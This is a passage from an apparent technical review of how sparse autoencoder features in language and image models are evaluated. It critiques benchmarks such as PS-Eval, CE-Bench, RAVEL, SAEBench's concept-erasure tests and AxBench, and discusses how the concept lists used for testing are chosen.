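Specificity rose from around layer 6, even though reconstruction got worse. Minegishi and colleagues take this to mean that deeper layers distinguish a word's meanings better. This is plausible, because each layer gives the model another chance to use the context, but specificity also rises when the strongest latent changes for reasons unrelated to meaning. If that latent were picked at random from 24,576, it would almost never be the same twice and specificity would be nearly 1, which is why they advise against relying on specificity alone. Accuracy is a safer guide because it would fall to 0.50 in that case. With the default dictionary size, it was 0.66 in layer 4 and 0.64 in layer 6. The same doubt applies to their finding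 that the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, helps to distinguish meanings. Autoencoders trained on its output had higher specificity than others in the same layer, but lower F1.

PS-Eval's most questionable assumption is that the strongest latent should represent the word's meaning. Suppose one latent fires at strength 10 on every use of "space", a second fires at 6 when the word refers to astronomy, and a third fires at 6 when it refers to a gap. This dictionary separates the meanings perfectly, yet PS-Eval counts a false positive because the first latent is always the strongest. The first latent stands for a word, so it isn't polysemantic in any troubling sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing whole patterns of activation instead.

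The choice of words and training text narrows the test further. Every target word is a single token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, which leaves out longer and rarer words. By default, the autoencoders were trained on text from Word-in-Context itself; training them on general web text instead gave higher recall but lower precision.

Results on other models are much worse. For a public autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, the strongest latent stayed the same on 74% of the same-meaning pairs and 70% of the different-meaning pairs, so whether it changed gave almost no information about meaning. A Pythia autoencoder did equally badly. These autoencoders may fail to separate meanings, or their strongest latents may respond to the word itself, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

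### Same subject, opposite story

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) used contrasting stories and no judge in *CE-Bench*. They chose 1,000 familiar subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of stories about each. GPT-4.1 first described the subject in an extreme form, then described its exact opposite without naming the subject, and wrote a short story for each description.

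Let $V_{1,i}$ and $V_{2,i}$ be latent $i$'s average activation over the tokens of the two stories. The contrastive score is the largest difference for any latent:

$$\max_i |V_{1,i} - V_{2,i}|$$

The independence score measures how unusual the pair is compared with the rest of the dataset. It is the largest value, over all latents, of

$$|(V_{1,i} + V_{2,i}) - \text{the average of this sum over all pairs}|$$

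(The benchmark also rescales these differences to a common range before taking the maximum.) The final score is the sum of the two minus a sparsity penalty.

The stories differ in many respects, though they are meant to differ in only one. In one pair, a computer in a "data metropolis" solves problems in genetics and weather forecasting, while a "Null Device" sits in a dusty corner and can't add two numbers. The largest difference could come from a latent for computing, for dust, for failure or for the word "no". CE-Bench never checks which latent produced it or what else that latent responds to, so it could come from a polysemantic latent as easily as from a monosemantic one.

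Taking the maximum also favours large dictionaries, because the more latents there are, the more likely it is that a useless one matches a concept by luck. Gulko and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They took this to mean that larger dictionaries separate concepts better, but scores would probably rise somewhat even if they didn't.

Their main evidence for the benchmark is its agreement with SAEBench's automated interpretability score. Across 48 autoencoders, the two scores ranked 70% of pairs in the same order without the sparsity penalty and 77% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement on those same 48, so the 77% is probably a little high. TopK was one of the two most interpretable designs on this benchmark but came last on PS-Eval. The two evaluations used different models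 and numbers of active latents, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat either ranking as settled.

### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a study of image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only one thing. They used an image-editing model to make two sets of paired images. In one set, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the other, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a busy scene.

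The final set has 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. The editing often went wrong, and human reviewers rejected 36% of the 2,504 scene pairs that had passed an automatic check. They reviewed every scene pair in the final set, but only the bird pairs that the automatic check had flagged. In a blind sample of unflagged bird pairs, they rejected about 11%, so some of the bird pairs probably still differ in more than one attribute or show a failed edit.

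Before using the pairs, Klotz and colleagues match latents to concepts on the original, labelled photographs. They allow several latents per concept, since feature splitting could leave no single latent that covers it:

1. Record whether each latent fires on each image, ignoring how strongly.
2. Choose the latent that best matches the concept's labels, with more weight on precision than on recall.
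3. Set aside the images on which that latent fires, and choose the latent that best matches the concept's remaining examples.
4. Treat the group as firing whenever any of its members fires.
5. Repeat until the group's F1 stops improving or it has three latents.

Suppose ten images show spotted breasts. One latent fires on six of them and on nothing else, so its F1 is 0.75. A second latent fires on the other four and on one image without spots. Together they fire on all ten with one false positive, and the F1 rises to 0.95.

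The method can't represent a concept that needs two latents at once, because any one member is enough to make the group fire. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a striped belly, which an autoencoder might split into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. But a group of those two latents would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies.

They then check whether the matched groups respond to the edits. For an attribute that the edit adds, let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the share of edited images on which its group fires, minus the share of original images on which it fires. Define $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ in the same way for the attribute that the edit removes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

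$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

For example, suppose an edit turns solid breasts into spotted ones in 100 pairs. The "spotted" group fires on 10 images before the edit and 50 after it, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.40. The "solid" group drops from 80 images to 55, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.25, and the score is 0.65 out of a possible 2. The scene edits only remove objects, so their maximum score is 1.

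Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents trained on activations from CLIP. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. This pattern was clearest for TopK autoencoders on birds, where the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, the match improved with size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, after which the TAPAScore declined for TopK and BatchTopK.

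Two designs were exceptions. JumpReLU's score was fairly stable on birds and declined on scenes only at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, kept improving on scenes up to 2,048 latents, although its scores on scenes were lower overall.

An untrained dictionary's score is subtracted from each match score, so chance matches shouldn't account for the whole gap. One possible reason for the gap is that a larger dictionary has more latents for particular combinations in the original photographs, such as a species in its usual setting. Such a latent would match the labels of every attribute the species has, but would not react when one attribute changes. It is unclear whether this applies to language models, because these dictionaries are far smaller than the ones used for them.

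The study shows that a good match on labelled data doesn't reliably predict a good response. Across autoencoders, the two scores correlated positively on birds, but on scenes the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Passing both tests is much stronger evidence that a latent stands for the attribute than passing only the first. However, the tests can't show whether the image model uses the latent, because they change only the input and measure only the latents.

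### RAVEL: moving one fact

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether changing one feature alters one fact and leaves related facts alone. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The attributes for its 3,552 cities are country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

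Suppose someone claims that a feature stands for a city's continent. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value at "Paris" with the one from Tokyo.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still "French".

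This is an interchange intervention. The value comes from a real input, so the feature always takes a value that it could have in normal use.

The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the source city's value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two:

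$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

If the continent changes as intended in 70% of cases, the cause score is 0.70. If the country stays the same in 60% of cases, the language in 90%, the latitude and longitude in 95% each, and the timezone in 70%, the isolation score is 0.82 and the overall score is 0.76.

Huang and colleagues generally use prompts that the model answers correctly, so an edit with no effect would score 1 for isolation and about 0 for cause, giving an average of about 0.50. In their experiments on Meta's Llama 2 7B, the sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that, with averages of 0.486 on new cities and other new entities and 0.468 on new prompts. The best method averaged 0.601 and 0.656.

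The autoencoder was at some disadvantage. The winning method searches for one or a few directions that change the target attribute and preserve the others, so its training objective closely matches the test. The autoencoder learned its latents without any labels, and a simple classifier then selected the ones relevant to each attribute. The autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which introduces further errors.

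A low isolation score can also result from how the model relates concepts. All five methods trained with labels had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. If a model derives a city's language partly from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan in the model should affect the language too. A feature that stood only for "country" would then get a lower isolation score.

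In SAEBench's version of RAVEL for autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask that selects which latents to copy from one city to the other. This makes the test fairer to the autoencoder, but the mask can select a very large group. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to find latents for a city's country in three autoencoders with about 65,000 latents each. It selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU autoencoder, 3,654 in the Matryoshka one and 2,828 in the TopK one. Even if copying such a group changes the country without changing the city's other attributes, that is little evidence that any one latent stands for "country".

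### Removing one concept from a classifier

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, designed two tests in which they delete latents and see what a probe can still read. Both are now part of SAEBench. The first, Spurious Correlation Removal, deliberately creates the kind of confusion described at the start of this section and checks whether the latents can undo it:

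1. Take biographies of professors and nurses, and make a biased set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman.
2. Train a probe on the biased set to tell the professions apart. It learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
3. Train a second probe to detect gender, and find the latents that contribute most to it.
4. Set those latents to zero, which removes their contribution from the reconstructed activations.
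5. Test the first probe on a balanced set containing men and women in both professions.

Step 3 ranks the latents by the size of an attribution score:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar{f}_i^{+} - \bar{f}_i^{-})$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ is the gender probe's direction, and $\bar{f}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{f}_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the target label. If a latent adds 0.5 to the probe's output per unit of activation, and its average activation is 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its score is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. The score is zero if the latent's average activation is the same on both.

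The result is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.30, or 0.50.

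The original version used the biased probe to select latents, and a language model then judged which were unrelated to profession. Its judgments agreed moderately with a person's. Scores with and without this judging step correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench leaves it out.

This test needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to go together. The second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, works on any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each class and find the latents that contribute most to it. They then delete the latents for one class at a time and measure the accuracy of every probe. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after they delete the latents for class $i$, then the score is

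$$\operatorname*{average}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{average}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If deleting a class's own latents lowers its probe's accuracy by 0.25 on average, and deleting another class's latents lowers it by 0.03, the score is 0.22. (This follows the averages in Karvonen and colleagues' later description of the test. The 2024 paper prints maxima instead, and both versions subtract the accuracies in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative.)

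Deleting a group of latents by setting them to zero is a demanding test of whether the group contains the whole concept, because this removes the concept only if the group includes nearly all the latents that carry it. In contrast, a researcher can change a model's behaviour by pushing a few latents to extreme values even if the concept is spread over many others. SAEBench tries deleting groups of 5 to 500 latents and focuses on groups of 20. A good score therefore supports the claim that a small group of latents captures a concept and is largely separate from the groups for other concepts. Each latent in the group may still stand for only a fragment of the concept.

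The results resemble those of the image study. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Spurious Correlation Removal scores fell for most designs, although automated interpretability scores rose. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting and absorption spread a concept over more latents. Scores still declined when they deleted larger groups of latents, so the cause isn't only that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a bigger dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders were again an exception and generally improved with size.

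The two tests give different results on sparsity, even though they are so similar. Autoencoders with more than 400 active latents scored better on Targeted Probe Perturbation but not on Spurious Correlation Removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse autoencoders have to combine several concepts in one latent. This could explain the first result, but not why the tests differ.

### Detecting a concept and using it

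These two tests change the latents but don't run the rest of the language model. They take only seconds because they apply a probe directly to the reconstructed activations. If deleting some latents ruins a gender probe's accuracy, those latents must have carried information about gender. But the researchers trained the probe to read that information, and the model's later layers may ignore it.

Some latents probably detect things the model doesn't use, because an autoencoder's training loss has no term for what later layers do with the activations. For example, a model might compute in an early layer whether a word begins with a capital letter, use that information in the next layer, and then carry it through ten more layers without using it again. An autoencoder trained on any of those layers could have a latent for capital letters that passes every test based on labelled or edited text,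 yet deleting that latent in a late layer would not change the model's output.

If deleting a latent changes nothing, the model may still use the concept, because another latent may carry the same information. The opposite mismatch also occurs, as with Paulo and colleagues' latent for producing words about reputation.

RAVEL provides better evidence that the model uses a feature, because the model itself has to give a different answer. Hoang and colleagues also test use directly. In one of their tasks, each prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list. They found nine latents in the TopK autoencoder that were active on nearly all such prompts. On prompts the model had answered correctly, deleting these nine cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The model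 clearly relies on at least some of the nine.

Even when a latent matters, its effect may vary with the context. Hoang and colleagues studied latents involved in copying, labelling, rule-following and translation. They deleted one latent at a time in many prompts and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed. Of 239 selections across three autoencoders, only three had an effect that pointed consistently in one direction. This isn't a sign that the latents are polysemantic, because a latent can do a single job without favouring any particular word. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

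Of the latents selected for a city's country, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a fixed effect. That share probably understates how consistent the important ones are, because the mask selected thousands of latents, many of which may have little to do with countries. A larger number had effects confined to a few directions, so deleting a latent for France could favour other countries in one prompt and other languages in another. Anyone editing a model would therefore need to test a latent's effect in the kinds of prompt where they plan to use it, even if its label accurately predicts when it fires.

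## How is the set of concepts chosen?

Concept-first tests can only find concepts their designers included. RAVEL, for example, tests for a city's continent but could have tested for its climate or football clubs instead. The choice of concepts affects how many a dictionary appears to capture and can decide whether a feature counts as monosemantic.

Testing units against a long list of concepts began with image models. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several datasets of labelled images into one called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they compared the image regions where it was most active with the regions labelled as each concept. If the shared area was more than 4% of the combined area, the unit counted as a detector of that concept. Making the list still took some judgment, as they merged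 labels that meant the same thing in different datasets and left out concepts with fewer than ten images.

Language research has no equally standard list of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built their own for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) because they found no suitable library at the scale of modern training text. Benchmarks for language models have taken their concepts from many sources, each of which favours some concepts over others.

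### Sources of concepts

The easiest source of concepts is a dataset that people have already labelled for another purpose, usually training classifiers, such as AG News or DBpedia. SAEBench takes its 35 sparse probing tasks from datasets like these, which cover professions, product reviews, news topics, languages and programming languages. The 113 tasks in sae-probes are more varied.

A classifier needs many examples of each class, so these datasets favour broad, common topics such as "business news" over narrow ones such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". A dictionary could have excellent features for thousands of narrow concepts without scoring any higher. Many of the datasets also give each text exactly one label. If a story about military software is labelled "business" in AG News, a good science and technology feature that fires on it counts as a false positive.

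Other benchmarks use properties that a rule determines, such as a token's first letter. These labels are exact and take almost no effort to produce. Parts of speech are nearly as clear-cut, although software or a person has to apply the rules of grammar. But such sets are narrow. A dictionary's performance on 26 letters may be weak evidence of how it handles irony or contract law. Researchers use letters mainly to study feature absorption.

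Dictionaries and knowledge bases supply longer lists. PS-Eval gets its word meanings from Word-in-Context, which draws on dictionaries such as WordNet, and CE-Bench gets its 1,000 subjects from Wikidata. These sources mostly list things that have names. They have an entry for Paris but probably none for the kind of contrast that "rather than" expresses, although at least one feature on Neuronpedia responds to that contrast.

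People can also label concepts specifically for research. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, cite CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labeled for aspects such as food and service. They consider such datasets invaluable for controlled experiments, but point out that the labels restrict the vocabulary and leave out concepts that aren't obvious to people. It is cheaper to use labels that people wrote for their own reasons. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the tags that people add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums.

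One quick way to choose concepts is to ask a language model for a list. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, got 100 concepts from GPT-4o this way, including "religion", "space" and "war". Such a list will probably favour common, easily named concepts.

Finally, researchers can use the labels of the features they are testing as the concept set. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this with labels from Neuronpedia. Such a list can be long and detailed, but it contains only concepts that an explainer assigned to features in the dictionary. If the dictionary has no feature for sarcasm, sarcasm will not be on the list, and the test can't reveal that the feature is missing.

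The table compares some of these sets. It also includes Atlas, the list by Madsen and colleagues, and the list in *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025), both of which their makers used to build interpretable models rather than to test features.

| Concept set | Size | Origin | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 concepts | Labelled image datasets | Visible things and qualities |
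| AG News | 4 topics | News categories | Broad topics |
| DBpedia | 14 categories | Encyclopedia categories | Broad kinds of named thing |
| SAEBench, sparse probing | 35 tasks | Existing classification datasets | Broad, common topics |
| sae-probes | 113 tasks | Existing classification datasets | Whatever researchers had already labelled |
| First letters | 26 letters | Spelling | One exact but narrow property |
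| Chess positions | 768 piece-and-square pairs | Rules of the game | One exact but narrow domain |
| CE-Bench | 1,000 subjects | Wikidata | Things with names |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 11 forums, with the 50 best matches kept | Users' tags | Popular main topics |
| Mack and colleagues | 100 concepts | GPT-4o | Simple, broad concepts |
| Bidusa and Markovitch | 100 concepts | Wikipedia's category graph | Concepts that vary a lot in the chosen texts |
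| Concept500 (AxBench) | 500 concepts for each of four model layers | Labels of the latents under test | Concepts that explainers attributed to the dictionary |
| Atlas | Over 33,000 concepts | Tags extracted from millions of documents | Concepts common in that text |

### Board games

Board games provide many concepts that can be labelled exactly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from written sequences of moves. The moves so far determine the position, so a program can label every token with facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". The 768 chess concepts in the table are one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

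The coverage score is the highest F1 that any latent achieves for each fact about the board, averaged over all facts. The board reconstruction score uses only latents with a precision of at least 95% for some fact, and measures how much of the position these latents reveal in new games.

In this setting, ordinary probes can read the position from the models' activations very accurately. If no latent matches "white knight on f3", the failure is therefore in the dictionary. With natural language, it is often unclear whether the model represents the concept at all.

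Even in a board game, researchers have to choose how to describe the position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied a model trained on Othello. Linear probes did badly at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece, but very well at reading whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Both descriptions follow exactly from the rules, so exact labels don't guarantee that the concepts are the ones the model uses.

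### AxBench: concepts from the dictionary's own labels

AxBench compares methods of detecting a concept in a model's activations and of steering the model, which means changing what it writes so that the concept appears. It covers two layers each of the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoders come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. Wu and colleagues made the benchmark's main concept set, Concept500, as follows:

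1. In November 2024, they collected Neuronpedia's labels for the latents at each of the four layers, up to about 16,000 per layer. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of them.
2. They sampled 500 labels for each layer, and GPT-4o-mini classified each one as text, code or mathematics.
3. For positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered instructions from the same category while working the concept into its answer. Its prompt told it to avoid copying words from the label if possible.
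4. For ordinary negatives, the Gemma model under test answered instructions from all three categories as it normally would. To save money, all the concepts shared these answers.
5. For hard negatives, which appear only in the test set, GPT-4o-mini listed up to ten words related to the concept and looked for an unrelated meaning of each. It then wrote answers that used the word in its other meaning.

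Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. One concept is labelled "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", and a natural hard negative for it would be a passage about the roots of a tree. Such a passage would expose a latent that responds to the word "root" in any sense, but hard negatives can't show whether a latent also responds to an unrelated concept.

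Another label is "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which could describe almost any text. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to return no hard negatives for concepts that were too broad or vague, so the least informative labels may also have had the easiest tests.

For detection, each method scores every token, and Wu and colleagues combine these into a score for the text. (They describe taking the highest token score in one place and the average in another.) For steering, GPT-4o-mini rates each output from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

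$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiment about enjoyable experiences. Steering with an SAE latent produced an answer that began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the attendees. This answer received 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. An answer steered by a prompt received 1, 2 and 2 respectively, for an overall score of 1.5.

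Steering adds a direction to the activations, and the results depend heavily on the strength used. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that worked best on five instructions, and tested it on another five. The table shows the average over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
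| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Steering vector trained on the positive texts | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of difference between random pairs of texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
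| SAE latent that the label came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation among positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT, which learns small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Finetuning the whole model (2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |

Two other detection methods, which trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens, scored below 0.5. Wu and colleagues also repeated the detection test with 3,600 extra negative texts, so only about 1% of the texts had the concept. The ranking of the methods changed little.

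The comparison between the two SAE rows is the most informative about the concept set. The latent that each label came from detected its concept with an average AUROC of only 0.695, even though a list made of a dictionary's own labels should favour the dictionary, since it leaves out every concept the dictionary missed. When Wu and colleagues ignored the label and searched the same dictionary for the latent that best separated the training texts, the average rose to 0.917. They measured this score on test texts, so luck in the search can't explain the rise. In many cases the dictionary must have had a latent that separated the texts well, but the label was attached to a different one.

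Some of the mismatch may come from how GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For example, a latent that fires on the word "rental" might be labeled "references to rental services". If GPT-4o-mini follows its prompt and writes about hiring a car without using that word, the latent won't fire, which lowers its score. The trained methods don't have this problem because they learn from texts written in the same way. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor SAE results are due at least partly to the limits of automatic labels.

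The high detection scores also warrant some caution, because a trained method could learn to recognise the writer instead of the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. Logistic regression on word counts scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this shortcut, but they make up only part of the test set.

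Choosing the latent with labelled texts did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe also steered poorly, despite excellent detection. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore not be good for producing it, so the steering results are weak evidence about whether a latent responds to a single concept.

### Replacing the labels

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's steering test but replaced the labels. They used layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B and posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects including cooking, law and physics. If a user had tagged a post "baseball", the post counted as a positive example of baseball. A latent counted as detecting the topic in a post if it fired on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the best one for each latent-tag pair.

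Because F1 depends on how common a concept is, it can't fairly compare a popular tag with a rare one. They instead calculated the F1 that a latent would have if every tag appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$. With recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, this is

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2r}{1 + r + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} f}$$

A latent with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 1% scores 0.88 if $\pi_0$ is 0.5, but only 0.14 if $\pi_0$ is 0.001. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the low value worked much better, and they think this is because people don't tag every topic they mention. Someone who mentions Europe in a post about applying for a PhD may not tag it "Europe", so a latent that correctly fires there is counted as a false alarm. When $\pi_0$ is low, false alarms reduce the score so much that only a high threshold can score well. With a high threshold, a post counts only if the latent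 fires on much of it, which usually means that the topic is central.

They then removed tags with fewer than 50 posts, along with latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches from the remaining pairs. They tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and used layer 17 and the other four forums to check it.

With these labels, steering scores on several forums came close to AxBench's LoRA result. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap nearly disappeared when the score counted only whether the concept was present. Testing 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels gave results similar to those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement doesn't come from a more lenient test.

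The improvement comes partly from how the latents were selected, not only from better labels. AxBench sampled its labels at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches they could find. Their selected latents still steered better than random ones when given their old Neuronpedia labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical Neuronpedia label. Simpler concepts can therefore change a comparison between methods even if the methods and the model stay the same.

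Tags also have biases. A latent must fire on more than 5% of a post's tokens (at least 11 in a 200-token post), which favours latents for general subjects over latents for particular words. Neuronpedia's labels have the opposite bias. The minimum of 50 posts favours popular topics. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that these topics may also be more common in the autoencoder's training data, which would make them more likely to have a latent.

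### Procedures for choosing concepts

Most researchers give little explanation of why their list contains the concepts it does. Bidusa and Markovitch are an exception, because their method inserts a small layer into a model and each number in that layer has to measure similarity to a named concept. They wanted 100 concepts that suit a given collection of texts, and set out three criteria:

- The concepts should capture the main ideas in the texts.
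- They should distinguish between different ideas.
- Together, they should preserve enough of the variation between texts that the layer doesn't lose too much information.

Their candidates come from Wikipedia's category graph, which links broad categories to narrower ones. To judge a concept $c$, they run its name or description through the model to get a direction $\hat{c}$. They then measure how much the texts vary along that direction, where $g(t)$ is the model's activation for text $t$:

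$$V(c) = \operatorname{Var}_t\left(\hat{c} \cdot g(t)\right)$$

The search starts with the broadest category. A narrower category qualifies if its variance exceeds its parent's by more than a set threshold. At each step, the search expands the category whose qualifying children have the highest average gain and adds those children to the list. If it runs out of categories before reaching 100 concepts, it lowers the threshold and continues.

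For example, suppose "sport" has a variance of 0.02, "football" has 0.05 and "chess" has 0.01. The gains over "sport" are 0.03 for "football" and −0.01 for "chess", so with a threshold of 0.01 the search would add "football" and leave out "chess". The result might well be the opposite in a collection of texts about board games. Bidusa and Markovitch intend the choice to depend on the texts, so that they can fit the list either to one task or to general text.

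A benchmark could use the same procedure, but it would have three problems. First, choosing by variance favours common concepts. If a text scores 1 when it is about the concept and 0 otherwise, and a share $p$ of texts are about it, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a concept found in half the texts and about 0.001 for a concept found in one in a thousand texts. Second, the search uses the model's own activations, so it tends to leave out concepts that the model represents weakly. That is sensible for building a layer, but a benchmark should be able to show that a model or dictionary lacks a concept. Third, the search scores each concept separately, so it could choose two that are nearly the same.

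Mack and colleagues chose their concepts to fit the size of their models. They were comparing steering in a new kind of language model, whose activations are sparse by design, with steering in an ordinary model with an autoencoder. Both models had about 1.3 billion parameters. They decided against Neuronpedia's concepts because they thought features in models this small tend to be broader than concepts from databases made for larger models. They instead used 100 simple concepts from GPT-4o to avoid putting either model at a disadvantage.

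The reasoning is plausible, and using one list for both models is fair. But a list of broad concepts can't show whether either model has narrow features, so the results don't test the assumption behind the list. The new model's concept score was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with about 0.18 for the ordinary model. Mack and colleagues steered with a combination of features in each case, so even a much larger difference would not show that single features stood for single concepts.

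For Atlas, Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into just over 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label passages with them. They have used it to label more than a trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Because the concepts come from documents, the set doesn't depend on what one person or language model happens to list. However, merging the tags required many decisions about which ones mean the same thing, and each decision affects how narrow a feature can be and still match a concept.

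A long list of concepts usually has to be sampled before testing, and random sampling reproduces any imbalance in the list. In AxBench's sample for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, 66.4% of the concepts are about ordinary text, 24.4% are about code and 9.2% are about mathematics. A dictionary that scored 0.90 on text, 0.70 on code and 0.50 on mathematics would average about 0.81 on this sample, but 0.70 on a sample with equal numbers from each category.

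Taking a fixed number of concepts from each branch of a taxonomy is a simple way to include small branches. The right weights depend on how the dictionary will be used, so neither average in the example is the correct one. Reporting the score for each branch lets readers apply their own weights. The taxonomy still matters, because splitting the "code" branch into ten programming languages would give code ten times as many concepts.

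### Coverage

Coverage is the share of concepts on a list that have a matching feature. For a fair measurement, the list should not depend on what the dictionary contains. One solution is to use a complete family of concepts, such as the chemical elements, so that nobody can leave out the members that lack a matching feature.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for the concepts in several categories. Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, but even the dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers then compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in the training data with whether each had a feature.

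Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature of their own. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was, by estimate, slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that ever fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens, or a little less often, to have an even chance. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents to have the same chance.

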